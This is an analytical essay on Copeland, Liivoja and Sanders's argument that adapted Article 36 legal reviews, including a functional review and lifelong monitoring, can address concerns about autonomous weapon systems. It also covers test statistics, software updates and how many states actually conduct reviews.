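# Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders on what legal reviews of autonomous weapons can address

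## Article 36 and the concerns about autonomous weapons

"The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems" is an article on the law of war by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, three lawyers based in Australia. States must conduct a legal review of a new weapon to find out whether using it would be unlawful. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders ask how far these reviews can address concerns about autonomous weapons, which select their own targets. They argue that states must adapt the usual review to autonomous weapons, and that an adapted review can secure compliance with existing law. They therefore conclude that existing law is suited to regulating these weapons. The *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* published the article online in 2022 and in volume 28, issue 2, pages 285 to 316. Defence research funding supported the work.

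Copeland joined the Australian Army's legal corps in 2006 and, according to the Australian National University (ANU), completed legal reviews of a range of new weapons for the Department of Defence. When he wrote for the *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) on the military-law site Articles of War, he was a colonel and the Australian Defence Force's director of operations and international law. The podcast *Law and the Future of War*, which Sanders co-edits, also introduced him as a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in reviewing weapons built on new technology. Sanders was an Australian Army legal officer in 2020, and her doctoral research was on accountability in international criminal law. Liivoja is a law professor at the University of Queensland, where he leads a research group on law and future warfare. He has attended the United Nations talks on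 autonomous weapons in academic and government delegations. All three argue for legal reviews from first-hand knowledge of the field, and Copeland also has a professional interest in the wider use of reviews.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is an existing example. Its operators launch it from behind the battle zone towards a designated area, where it circles and searches for radar emissions. When it detects a radar, it attacks without further instruction, as Liivoja's research group explains in the University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020).

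The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the mechanism more generally in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After activation, sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", for instance the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The description includes mines but excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

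Not all governments accept such a broad definition. In 2018 China proposed criteria that included indiscriminate effect, the impossibility of stopping the weapon and an ability to learn beyond human expectations; the University of Queensland group observed that no existing weapon meets them. Specialists are not entirely consistent either. Copeland's doctoral thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, treats an attack in Libya with Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which a United Nations panel reported in 2021, as the first recorded use of an AWS in armed conflict. That can be true only if the definition excludes mines and the Harpy. Under the broad definition, states have fielded AWS for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and under human supervision. The ICRC warns that militaries are now loosening those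 constraints.

### What Article 36 requires

The duty to conduct a legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 states parties. The Protocol belongs to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, but Article 36 also binds states in peacetime. Whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon that is new to it, or a new means or method of fighting, the state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

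The standard explanation of Article 36 is the ICRC's handbook for governments, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006). According to the guide, the duty covers all types of weapons and the ways armed forces plan to use them. "New" means new to the state, so a rifle that other armies have carried for years still needs a review when a state first buys it. A weapon needs another review if a modification alters its function.

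The term "means" of warfare is broader still. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, takes it to include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He includes the AI systems that Israel's military used to identify people and buildings in Gaza as possible targets, although these systems are not AWS and human officers made the final decisions. He cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support.

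Article 36 requires a review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. According to Buchan, the review can be fairly light at the study stage but should become more thorough once development begins. A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review, whatever the manufacturer or another government has concluded. A weapon that passed review at an earlier stage may need only a shorter check before it enters service.

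Because Article 36 covers weapons whose use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions. A reviewer must reject poison, which is unlawful however an army uses it. If a weapon is lawful only in some circumstances, the reviewer attaches conditions to its use, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders give the example of a mortar or artillery piece, whose effects spread over a wide area. In a passage that Buchan quotes, they suggest that the reviewer may recommend against firing it at military objectives among or near civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to those civilians.

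The duty is less certain for states outside the Protocol. The ICRC argues that it applies to them too, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. The United States has had a formal review procedure since 1974, but it conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of treaties.

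### The traditional review

Article 36 does not prescribe a method for legal reviews. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) trace the established four-step method to the ICRC guide.

The reviewer first decides whether the object is a weapon, means or method of warfare that needs a review, and identifies its normal or expected use. Components can complicate this step. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review must include a targeting sensor when the sensor is a critical component of a missile system.

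Reviewers next check whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon. Treaties ban chemical weapons, blinding lasers and, for states that have joined the relevant convention, anti-personnel mines. Customary law adds other prohibitions. No treaty bans AWS as a class, so an AWS will usually pass this step unless it carries a munition that is itself illegal.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general prohibitions. One forbids weapons of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury, which the reviewer assesses largely on medical evidence, such as the size of the wound a projectile makes. Another forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or because nobody can limit their effects as IHL requires. To assess this, the reviewer looks at accuracy, failure rates and the area the weapon covers.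 Some AWS could fail this test. The ICRC argues that a system whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot predict or control what it will do.

The last step covers other considerations of law and policy. Sanders and Copeland include the Martens Clause, a treaty clause that invokes the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. In his 2024 account of this step, Copeland mentions only national policy, such as a limit on use that a government adopts beyond what the law requires.

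All four steps assess the weapon in its normal or expected use, meaning the use its makers designed it for or the armed forces intend. The reason, according to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, is that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, "for almost any weapon can be misused". A soldier who fires an accurate rifle at a crowd of civilians commits a crime, but that does not make the rifle an illegal weapon.

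### The rules left to commanders

The traditional review says little about the targeting rules, the part of IHL that governs attacks.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Buchan takes an example from the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood because something rustled probably breaks this rule, but probably does not if the soldier is on enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood.

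Proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A commander who destroys a single supply truck, expecting to kill dozens of civilians in the market beside it, would plainly breach this rule. The rule on precautions in attack requires a commander to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even when the expected harm is not excessive. If the truck will still be there at night, when the market is empty, the commander may have to wait.

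All these judgements depend on facts that nobody has while a weapon is still in procurement. Sanders and Copeland take a heavy machine gun as their example. The reviewer of a hand-operated gun goes through the four steps without asking whether it will spare the wounded or tell civilians from fighters. These questions are left out because the reviewer presumes that the human gunner will obey the law, and because courts and military discipline exist for gunners who do not. If the same gun becomes part of an AWS that defends a position by itself, the reviewer can no longer presume this and would have to examine the targeting rules in detail. Copeland proposes doing so through a functional review, an extra step that tests whether an AWS can perform its targeting functions in compliance with IHL.

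The contrast is slightly overstated. The ICRC guide lists proportionality among the general rules for reviewers to consider, and notes that a weapon with a very wide destructive radius may be hard to use lawfully near civilians. So reviewers using the older method also consider targeting rules, as far as the weapon's characteristics allow. With an AWS, much more of the outcome depends on those characteristics, because the software does part of what the gunner used to do.

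### Three kinds of concern

Much of the opposition to AWS rests on the fear that they will lead to breaches of the targeting rules. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and its sensor profile is fairly stable. A house becomes a military objective when fighters shoot from it, but the cues that reveal this depend on context, so a generalised profile captures them poorly. Attacks on people are even harder, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded between activation and strike becomes protected. The ICRC infers that a commander must judge in advance every strike an AWS might make throughout the area and period in which it is active, and that this is possible only under strict limits.

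The University of Queensland group objects to a common argument that AWS are inherently illegal because they cannot distinguish civilians or weigh proportionality. This argument treats the weapon as if it were a combatant. The legal duties stay with the people who plan and decide on attacks, and they must consider, among other things, how the weapon is expected to behave. The ICRC agrees that the duties belong to humans. It remains unclear how well a planner, or a reviewer before them, can know what the weapon will do.

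A separate concern is responsibility. If an AWS kills civilians whom nobody meant to kill, there may be no one a court or a superior can fairly hold to account. Richard Moyes develops the point in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a paper for Article 36, a British non-profit named after the treaty provision. Moyes is less worried that no one will be accountable than that a commander will be formally accountable but not reasonably responsible, because the institution authorised a system with too much freedom of action.

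The moral objection is that a machine process should not determine whether a human being dies, and it would remain even if every strike were lawful and every commander answerable. The ICRC separates this objection from its legal analysis and holds that states must address it in addition to satisfying the law. In Buchan's view, Article 36 requires a legal assessment, not an ethical one, so a reviewer who considers only the treaty can approve a weapon that many people would find abhorrent.

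Legal review has nevertheless become one of the few points on which governments in the AWS debate agree. The Group of Governmental Experts that discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW expert group) drew up eleven guiding principles, which the convention's parties endorsed in 2019. Principle (e) repeats Article 36 almost word for word, but adds a reference to "States' obligations under international law" to accommodate countries outside the Protocol. It does not mention AWS. The campaign group said the principle restates an existing duty and adds nothing of value.

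Liivoja rates the agreement more highly in *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes* (2024). He recalls that in the early meetings, states that wanted a ban distrusted legal reviews, partly because the governments that praised reviews most also resisted any new binding rules. By 2023 the expert group had agreed by consensus on wording specific to AWS, under which reviewers should consider technical performance, intended use, and the possible tasks and types of target. Liivoja thinks states don't have to choose between legal reviews and new law. If they prohibited unpredictable AWS, for example, each state would still need a legal review to establish whether a given system was predictable.

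## The authors' case that legal reviews can test the targeting rules

Two of the three authors had made the core of the argument in 2020 with their machine gun example. Once software does some of the gunner's work, and nobody checks its choice of target before the gun fires, the reviewer has to find out whether the system can do that work lawfully, and in which conditions. The reviewer can then approve the system for conditions in which it performs well enough and rule out its use in others.

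Even for a gun that only defends a position, this adds many rules to the review. Sanders and Copeland mention the duty of constant care towards civilians, the ban on denying quarter (refusing to let enemies survive), and the protection of enemies who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to continue). They want the reviewer to assess, as far as possible, every IHL rule that is directly or indirectly relevant to the weapon's normal or expected use.

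Copeland gives a further reason in *A Functional Approach* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy at West Point. He argues that as long as no treaty prohibits AWS, the legal risk comes less from the weapons themselves than from how armed forces use them. An AWS that fires ordinary bullets accurately could well pass the four traditional steps even if its software often mistakes farmers for soldiers in poor light.

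Only some parts of an AWS need this scrutiny. Sanders and Copeland expected the first AWS to be existing weapons with added software, and pointed to the M113 armoured personnel carriers that the Australian Defence Force and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems were then testing for "optionally manned operations". A reviewer can build on an earlier review of the weapon and concentrate on the functions that the software has taken over. The vehicle and its radio matter only as far as they enable or restrict autonomous operation. Losing radio contact behind a hill, for example, matters a good deal if the commander relies on the radio to call off an attack.

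### From test results to restrictions

Before anyone can judge a test result, the reviewing state has to decide how well the weapon must perform. IHL offers a standard for human attackers. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required a "reasonable belief" that a person or object was a lawful target. Sanders and Copeland suggest that a state may demand more than this of an AWS, for ethical and policy reasons. They name no figure and leave the state to work out what "reasonable" means for software. This leaves a gap in the method, because a test produces a rate over many trials, and IHL has no rule for converting that rate into a judgment about whether a belief was reasonable on the facts of one attack.

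Once there is a standard, engineers and lawyers can record the results in a matrix. In Sanders and Copeland's proposal, one row might cover distinguishing a particular military objective from a civilian object, and show what data the system needs and how light, distance, obstructions and terrain affect the task. Copeland and Luke Reynolds had earlier suggested testing in stages, from a review of the code through simulation to physical trials, so that developers find weaknesses while they can still correct them. If they can't correct a weakness, they can program the system to refer the decision to a human.

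Sanders and Copeland illustrate the outcome with a drone that can recognise a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres, but has to come within 30 metres to do so when smoke or cloud obscures the object. They would have the reviewer recommend restrictions on this task, the obvious one being a ban on attacking obscured targets from more than 30 metres away. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue more generally that the lawfulness of many military AI systems depends more on the circumstances of use than on their design. They conclude that a robust review has to identify the conditions for lawful use, not just decide whether a system is permitted or prohibited.

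A human pilot could follow the 30-metre rule. An AWS can do so only if its software reliably detects smoke and measures distance, and the reviewer would also have to test those abilities. Otherwise the armed forces could launch the drone only when they expect clear air for the whole mission. Sanders and Copeland accept that some control mechanism must deal with such differences, but they do not describe one.

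In the 2022 article, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders apply their approach to three fictional autonomous weapon systems at different stages of development and acquisition. The stage affects what a reviewer can achieve, because a developer can still retrain a prototype's software, while a state buying a finished product may have to restrict its use or reject it.

Buchan describes a case of this kind, citing their article. An unmanned vehicle carries a machine gun and selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests it distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable terrain and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only in conditions in which it can comply with the principle of distinction. But the example describes only the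 extremes. A commander who wants to send the vehicle out at moderate speed in light rain needs to know the conditions in which it becomes too inaccurate, and finding them takes many more tests.

The older part of the review can also lead to restrictions. Buchan, again citing the article, would limit autonomous incendiary weapons to structures or vehicles with nobody present, because of the rule against unnecessary suffering. Even this restriction creates a targeting problem for an AWS, since the software has to tell an empty vehicle from an occupied one.

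### What a reviewer can test under each rule

Distinction is the easiest targeting rule to measure. Testers can present a system with thousands of military and civilian vehicles and count its mistakes, and Sanders and Copeland expect testing to establish the accuracy and reliability of this function with some mathematical precision. But the share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles also depends on the traffic where the system is used. Suppose that a system attacks 95% of the military trucks it encounters and, by mistake, 2% of the civilian ones. On a road with equal numbers of each, about 2% of its strikes would hit civilian trucks. On a road with fifty civilian trucks for every military one, more than half would. The system's error rate is the same on both roads, so a reviewer who looked only at that rate would miss the reason to keep the system off the second road.

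The Lieber Institute's *Same but Different* gives a naval example. During testing, an autonomous system that attacks hostile vessels by their features mistakes friendly fishing boats for warships because they share some of those features. The reviewer might propose additional equipment for telling friend from foe, or require a human to intervene before any engagement. With the equipment, the weapon would still be autonomous, but it would need new tests. If a person must approve every engagement, the review has dealt with the problem by removing the autonomy, and the weapon is no longer an AWS under the usual definition.

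Proportionality is harder to test. Testers can examine much of what determines the expected civilian harm, such as the blast size, the accuracy of the aim and how well the sensors detect people nearby. Some systems already make such estimates. According to Buchan, Israel's Iron Dome predicts whether an incoming missile or mortar round will hit a populated area, and estimates when it can intercept safely given the falling debris. Testers can compare these predictions with what happens.

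Military advantage, the other side of the comparison, depends on the particular attack. Destroying a bridge that an enemy column is about to cross offers a much greater advantage than destroying it a week after the column has gone, although the weapon's sensors would give the same reading both times. No test during procurement can establish whether a given number of civilian deaths would be excessive, because there is not yet an attack whose military advantage can be weighed against them.

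A commander can, however, set limits at the time of the attack, for instance by confining the weapon to air-defence radars and having it abort if it detects anyone within a certain distance. A reviewer can test in advance whether the weapon will stay within such limits. The commander still has to judge whether the limits suit the operation, and that judgement may become outdated while the weapon is in the air. *Same but Different* adds that the operator may not know when or where the strike will happen.

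When a system's intended use makes excessive harm likely, Buchan would require the reviewer to warn commanders and to insist on a careful estimate of civilian harm before every attack. Commanders should also consider waiting until fewer civilians are at risk, or using a more precise or less destructive munition. His example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza that tracked suspected fighters to their homes, but the same reasoning would apply to an AWS.

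Waiting and changing the munition are precautions in attack. Article 57 of the Protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The reviewer can test what the weapon allows its users to do. Testers can measure how quickly a drone responds to an order to abort, how often it loses its radio link, and whether its users can confine it to a chosen area and period. But they cannot determine what will be feasible in a particular attack, because that depends on the alternatives open to the commander. A good test record does not by itself justify sending the AWS if a remotely piloted drone was also available and would have spared the family next door.

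### Why performance matters if the duties belong to people

This programme is in some tension with the view of Liivoja's University of Queensland group that distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons. Sanders and Copeland refer to an acceptable standard of "machine compliance", and Copeland wants to test whether an AWS can perform its functions in compliance with IHL. Taken literally, these phrases imply that the machine has duties that only people can have.

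The positions are compatible if the tests are meant to help people meet their own duties. Sanders and Copeland justify examining the machine gun more closely on the ground that the individuals who deploy it "on their behalf", and the state that uses it, must do so consistently with their obligations. Planners who choose an AWS for an attack will not see it select its target and can rarely examine its software themselves, so they depend on what testers and reviewers have found.

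Artillery officers depend on firing tables in much the same way. The tables have no legal duties, but an officer who ignores them may break the law, and one whose tables are inaccurate may kill civilians despite acting in good faith.

It follows that no single error rate can make an AWS lawful everywhere. A crude recognition system may be acceptable in a stretch of sea that planners have established contains only enemy warships, while a much better one may be unacceptable in a town. It also follows that a review is of little use if its findings don't reach the weapon's users. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting at which several participants wanted the users of an AWS and their legal advisers to know the operational conditions, command arrangements and threats for which the reviewer had assessed it. The users could then tell whether a new situation required another review or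 only ordinary legal advice.

### Copeland's functional review

Copeland developed the idea into a general method in his doctoral thesis, and Brill published his book on the subject, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in 2025. In the thesis he concludes that the traditional review cannot determine whether an AWS is legal, and proposes adding a functional review and extending the process to cover the weapon's whole life.

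The functional review covers the software, including any AI, and only those functions that the targeting rules regulate. It may come before the traditional steps, or after them when a state adds AI to a weapon it already has. *A Functional Approach* lists eight elements. The reviewer identifies the IHL rules that govern a function, the standard of compliance they require, the operational context in which the AWS will perform the function, and the relevant technical and performance data. The reviewer then uses this information to analyse the legal risk in each context. The remaining elements are the level of human control needed to keep the use lawful, the lines of human responsibility, and any legal risk from poor reliability, predictability or explainability.

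For the drone in smoke, the risk analysis would show the difference between 300 and 30 metres. When considering human control, the reviewer might then find an alternative to the 30-metre limit, such as having a person approve any strike on an obscured target from further away. Copeland wants specialists from several disciplines to take part, and tests in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. A state can apply its own AI policy at the same time, which may be stricter than the law. The eight elements give a reviewer a thorough agenda, but they do not include a threshold at which legal risk becomes too high, so each state still has to set its own.

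Copeland divides the longer process into three stages. In the informative stage, lawyers explain the state's legal obligations to the people who design and develop the AWS. The determinative stage includes the traditional steps and ends with a decision on legality before the weapon is used in war. In the governance stage, the state monitors whether the weapon remains lawful in service. Sanders and Copeland had suggested that a review in the field could deal with small operational changes, while larger ones, such as introducing machine learning, might need analysis at the strategic level of government. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders also favour review throughout a weapon's life, although Buchan denies that Article 36 requires continuous review.

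The informative stage makes sense for software, which is easier to change early than late. But lawyers who have advised on a design for years may find it awkward to reject the result, so the state would do well to give the final decision to someone else.

Australia adopted the functional review in its revised 2024 guide to legal reviews. Part I contains definitions, responsibilities and an overview of the process, and Part II sets out the traditional steps for legal officers. Part III adds further analysis for new and emerging technology, including AWS, based on the functional review. The guide also extends the review of AWS to run from a weapon's inception through its time in service. In a passage quoted by Buchan, it allows a reviewer to find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". The drone and the vehicle-mounted gun would need this form of approval.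 Publishing such a guide was unusual, and Copeland had written in his thesis that no state had publicly disclosed how it reviews AWS.

Copeland was a senior lawyer in the Australian Defence Force when he announced the revision, so its adoption is weak evidence of independent support. The method's other advocates also come from a small circle. Goussac and Liivoja recommend a wider form of it in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), in which states would examine any function of a military AI system that international law regulates, without dwelling on whether the system counts as a "new" weapon, means or method. At the time, they were preparing a collection of good practices with Copeland, Sanders and two other colleagues.

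Government officials have discussed legal reviews of AWS at a series of expert meetings. Copeland chaired the second, which brought together experts from eight states in Sydney in April 2024 (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024). At the third, which the Australian government convened in Geneva in March 2025, officials presented their national practices (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

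Copeland announced in March 2024 that Australia would try out the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months. That period ended by March 2026, and the government does not appear to have published the results. In the same month, The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) said that a new Defence policy, which commits the department to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapons, "reads more like a statement of intent". The best-developed version of the authors' proposal is therefore official guidance in at least one country, but there is still no public example of a real AWS that has gone through it.

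## Whether a legal review can show that an autonomous weapon will comply

Sanders and Copeland conceded in 2020 that few states had much practice in legal reviews and that no standard methods existed. But they argued that a proper review can keep inherently unlawful AWS out of use and restrict the use of others where those weapons cannot "predictably and reliably comply" with IHL. Critics doubt that tests can predict this. Lawyers also disagree about how long a favourable review remains valid, and most states may not conduct reviews at all.

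### What tests can prove

Suppose testers show an AWS 300 vehicles under the conditions in which an army plans to use it, and it identifies every one correctly. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

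The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames of film showing the same truck count as little more than one trial. The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Four kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, and establishing a separate 1% limit for each would take 18,000 faultless trials. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warned that this kind of testing requires significant technical and financial resources.

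Buchan gives four reasons why good test results may not carry over to war. One is that developers often cannot explain why a modern AI system behaves as it does, so he writes that a good record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". This matters less under the tested conditions, where the calculation works whether or not anyone understands the software, but it matters a great deal outside them. If every military truck in the trials stood on mud and every civilian truck on tarmac, the software may have learned to recognise mud. It would get a perfect score in testing, but in use it could mistake a farmer's truck in a wet field for a military one.

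Poor training data can cause the same kind of failure. A system trained on incomplete, synthetic or biased data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Boulanin made a similar point about software in general, which relies on its designers' model of the world and can react unexpectedly to events the model leaves out. New test data help only if they come from a different source. If the testers take their 300 vehicles from the developers' collection, the trials will have the same gaps as the training.

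Buchan's third difficulty is that some systems keep learning after deployment, so the weapon in use is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests.

The last is deliberate interference. An attacker might hack into an AWS and reprogram it to attack civilians, or change the appearance of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. An error rate from ordinary trials is a poor guide to this risk, because nobody in those trials was trying to cause errors. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools the software can use it repeatedly, so a system that was wrong once in a hundred trials may be wrong nearly every time.

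Buchan still leaves a role for reviews of such weapons, but he puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive purposes or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If these restrictions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may find that the armed forces cannot lawfully use the weapon.

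This is a good reply to the claim that a review must prove safety everywhere, but it depends on whether doubt counts against approving a weapon. Article 36 obliges a state to "determine" whether a weapon's use would be unlawful, and has no rule for a reviewer who cannot tell. A reviewer who follows Buchan will restrict or refuse a weapon when the evidence is limited. If there is pressure to equip an army at war, however, a reviewer may approve the weapon because nobody has shown that it fails.

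The restrictions have weaknesses too. A gun that only defends a base can still kill a civilian who walks up to the fence. Human control may be less effective than expected because of what Boulanin calls "automation bias", operators' tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. A reviewer who relies on human approval should therefore test the operator and the software together.

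The most useful evidence would be a comparison of a weapon's error rates in testing and in combat, under the conditions its reviewer approved. Similar rates would make a strong case for restricted approval. If errors were much more frequent in combat, reviewers would have to widen their safety margins or refuse more weapons. No government appears to have published such a comparison for an AWS.

### When a weapon needs another review

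Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders favour reviewing a weapon throughout its life, which is more than Buchan thinks Article 36 requires. In his view, an existing weapon becomes "new" only when it undergoes a material change. Software that passively defends a state's own computer networks would need another review if programmers modified it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone would not need one just because engineers made it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan would also require a new review whenever the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.

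The CCW expert group's 2023 report gives Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders some support. According to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it requires states to ensure compliance with international law throughout the life of these weapons. But states could do this by means other than repeated legal reviews, such as training and supervision, so the report does not settle whether they must repeat the review.

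Buchan's rule works best when somebody decides to change the weapon. Developers can stop a system's learning before it enters service, and then it changes only when they update it. If they let it learn in the field, it can change without anyone deciding that it should. Each adjustment may be too small to count as material, although a month of them could alter what the weapon attacks. To apply the rule, the state would have to keep measuring the weapon's behaviour. That measurement is a large part of what Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders want from lifelong review, so the two positions on learning weapons are closer in practice than in law.

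Reviews in the field raise a legal problem because Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and these reviews may come after a weapon's behaviour has changed. If an AWS learns a new behaviour in its first week and lawyers examine it in the fourth, the state may have used it for three weeks in a way that nobody reviewed. A series of field reviews can satisfy Article 36 only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. The state must then limit the weapon's learning to what reviewers can foresee.

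That limit depends on legal risk. A system that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle does the same task more efficiently, and needs no further review if the risk to civilians stays the same. But if it learned to destroy more targets by firing when civilians are closer than the original review assumed, the state would have to block that change or review it before the weapon could act on it.

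Even within such limits, units that learn separately may each come to behave differently, and reviewers would have to get access to them during a war. It would be simpler to switch off learning in the field, retrain the software at a central site and send every unit the same tested update. This would also greatly weaken the ICRC's objection that a weapon that changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature.

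Updates can be urgent, though. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough describe a scenario discussed at a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. To remain effective, the opposing army may have to update its targeting software within hours, and the enemy will soon try something else. McKee and Colclough see the same cycle of rapid innovation in Ukraine.

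Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the front line. They suggest that unit lawyers could conduct preliminary reviews, or theatre commands could review modifications to a system whose basic version has already passed. The central office could also set up a board to fast-track urgent cases. They want the Army to define "substantial modification" more strictly and to decide when retraining a system on new enemy tactics requires a review.

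The update has not changed the weapon's intended use, which is still to attack tanks. But software that has learned to accept a large vehicle covered in tyres may also accept a farm trailer carrying a load of them. The 300 faultless trials don't rule this out, because they tested the old version. Reviewers would miss the danger if they judged whether a change was "material" or "substantial" only by the weapon's purpose, but would notice it if they also considered the error rate.

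Moving the decision closer to the front does not remove this difficulty. Buchan accepts that commanders and their legal advisers can carry out a legal review, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to people who have it. A workable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update, with extra cases for the new deception, and to call in a lawyer when errors involving civilian objects increase. Computers could run many of these tests in simulation within hours. Physical trials would take longer, so a commander might have to use the update under tighter restrictions in the meantime.

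Governments have not settled the matter either. In the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski list it among the main challenges that emerged from a 2023 expert meeting. Test records from before and after many updates would help settle it. Buchan's rule would be enough if changes that engineers considered minor almost never increased errors involving civilians. If such changes often increased those errors, states would need to check every version, regardless of what Article 36 strictly requires.

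### Whether states conduct reviews, and who can check

*Keeping up with conflict*, a July 2019 article on the Australian security policy site The Strategist, reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct legal reviews, although more than 170 are party to the Protocol. Australia and New Zealand were the only countries on record in the Asia–Pacific, a region that includes China. Buchan still relied on the figure of fewer than 20 in 2026, and there does not seem to be a newer count. Writing for the Lieber Institute in 2024, Liivoja put the number at "a handful of States", though he noted that Estonia and Finland had formalised their procedures and France had issued instructions for its reviewers.

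Even 20 out of 170 would overstate compliance with the treaty, since the known reviewers include the United States and Israel, which are not parties. Some governments may conduct reviews without announcing them, so the true number of reviewers could be higher. A lack of staff and money probably explains part of the gap. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2023) supported legal reviews in a statement on AWS, but said that reviewing these weapons would require considerable human and financial resources. A small state that buys a finished AWS has the same duty to review it as the manufacturer's government, but far fewer engineers.

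States outside the Protocol have a duty to review weapons only if that duty also exists in customary law. Custom normally rests on what states do and on their belief that the law requires it. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside to show that they would follow the rule without it. Buchan considers whether wide membership could itself be evidence of custom, especially since states had already included a duty to review in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. He objects that most parties probably do not comply and that the practice of non-parties suggests there is no customary duty. The United States expressly denies that the duty is customary, while Israel praises legal reviews as "the best instrument" for ensuring lawful means of warfare but says that Article 36 does not bind it.

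The duty to review weapons may also rest on the Geneva Conventions, which require states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, an obligation that is also customary. Buchan and the ICRC infer from this obligation that a state must review a weapon before fielding it. McKee and Colclough likewise think that a state's general commitments under the law of war imply a responsibility to assess new weapons. Buchan points out that this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it covers only IHL and does not yet apply when a state first studies a weapon. States that are not party to Additional Protocol I could therefore leave out the early legal advice that Copeland's method relies on.

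Outsiders can rarely check the reviews that do take place. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) pointed out that states need not disclose their reviews and that no international body oversees them. According to the ICRC, other parties to the Protocol may ask a state about its internal procedures, but the answer would not show whether a particular decision was sound. Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for secrecy, but adds that it leads to scepticism about whether they review their weapons rigorously, or at all.

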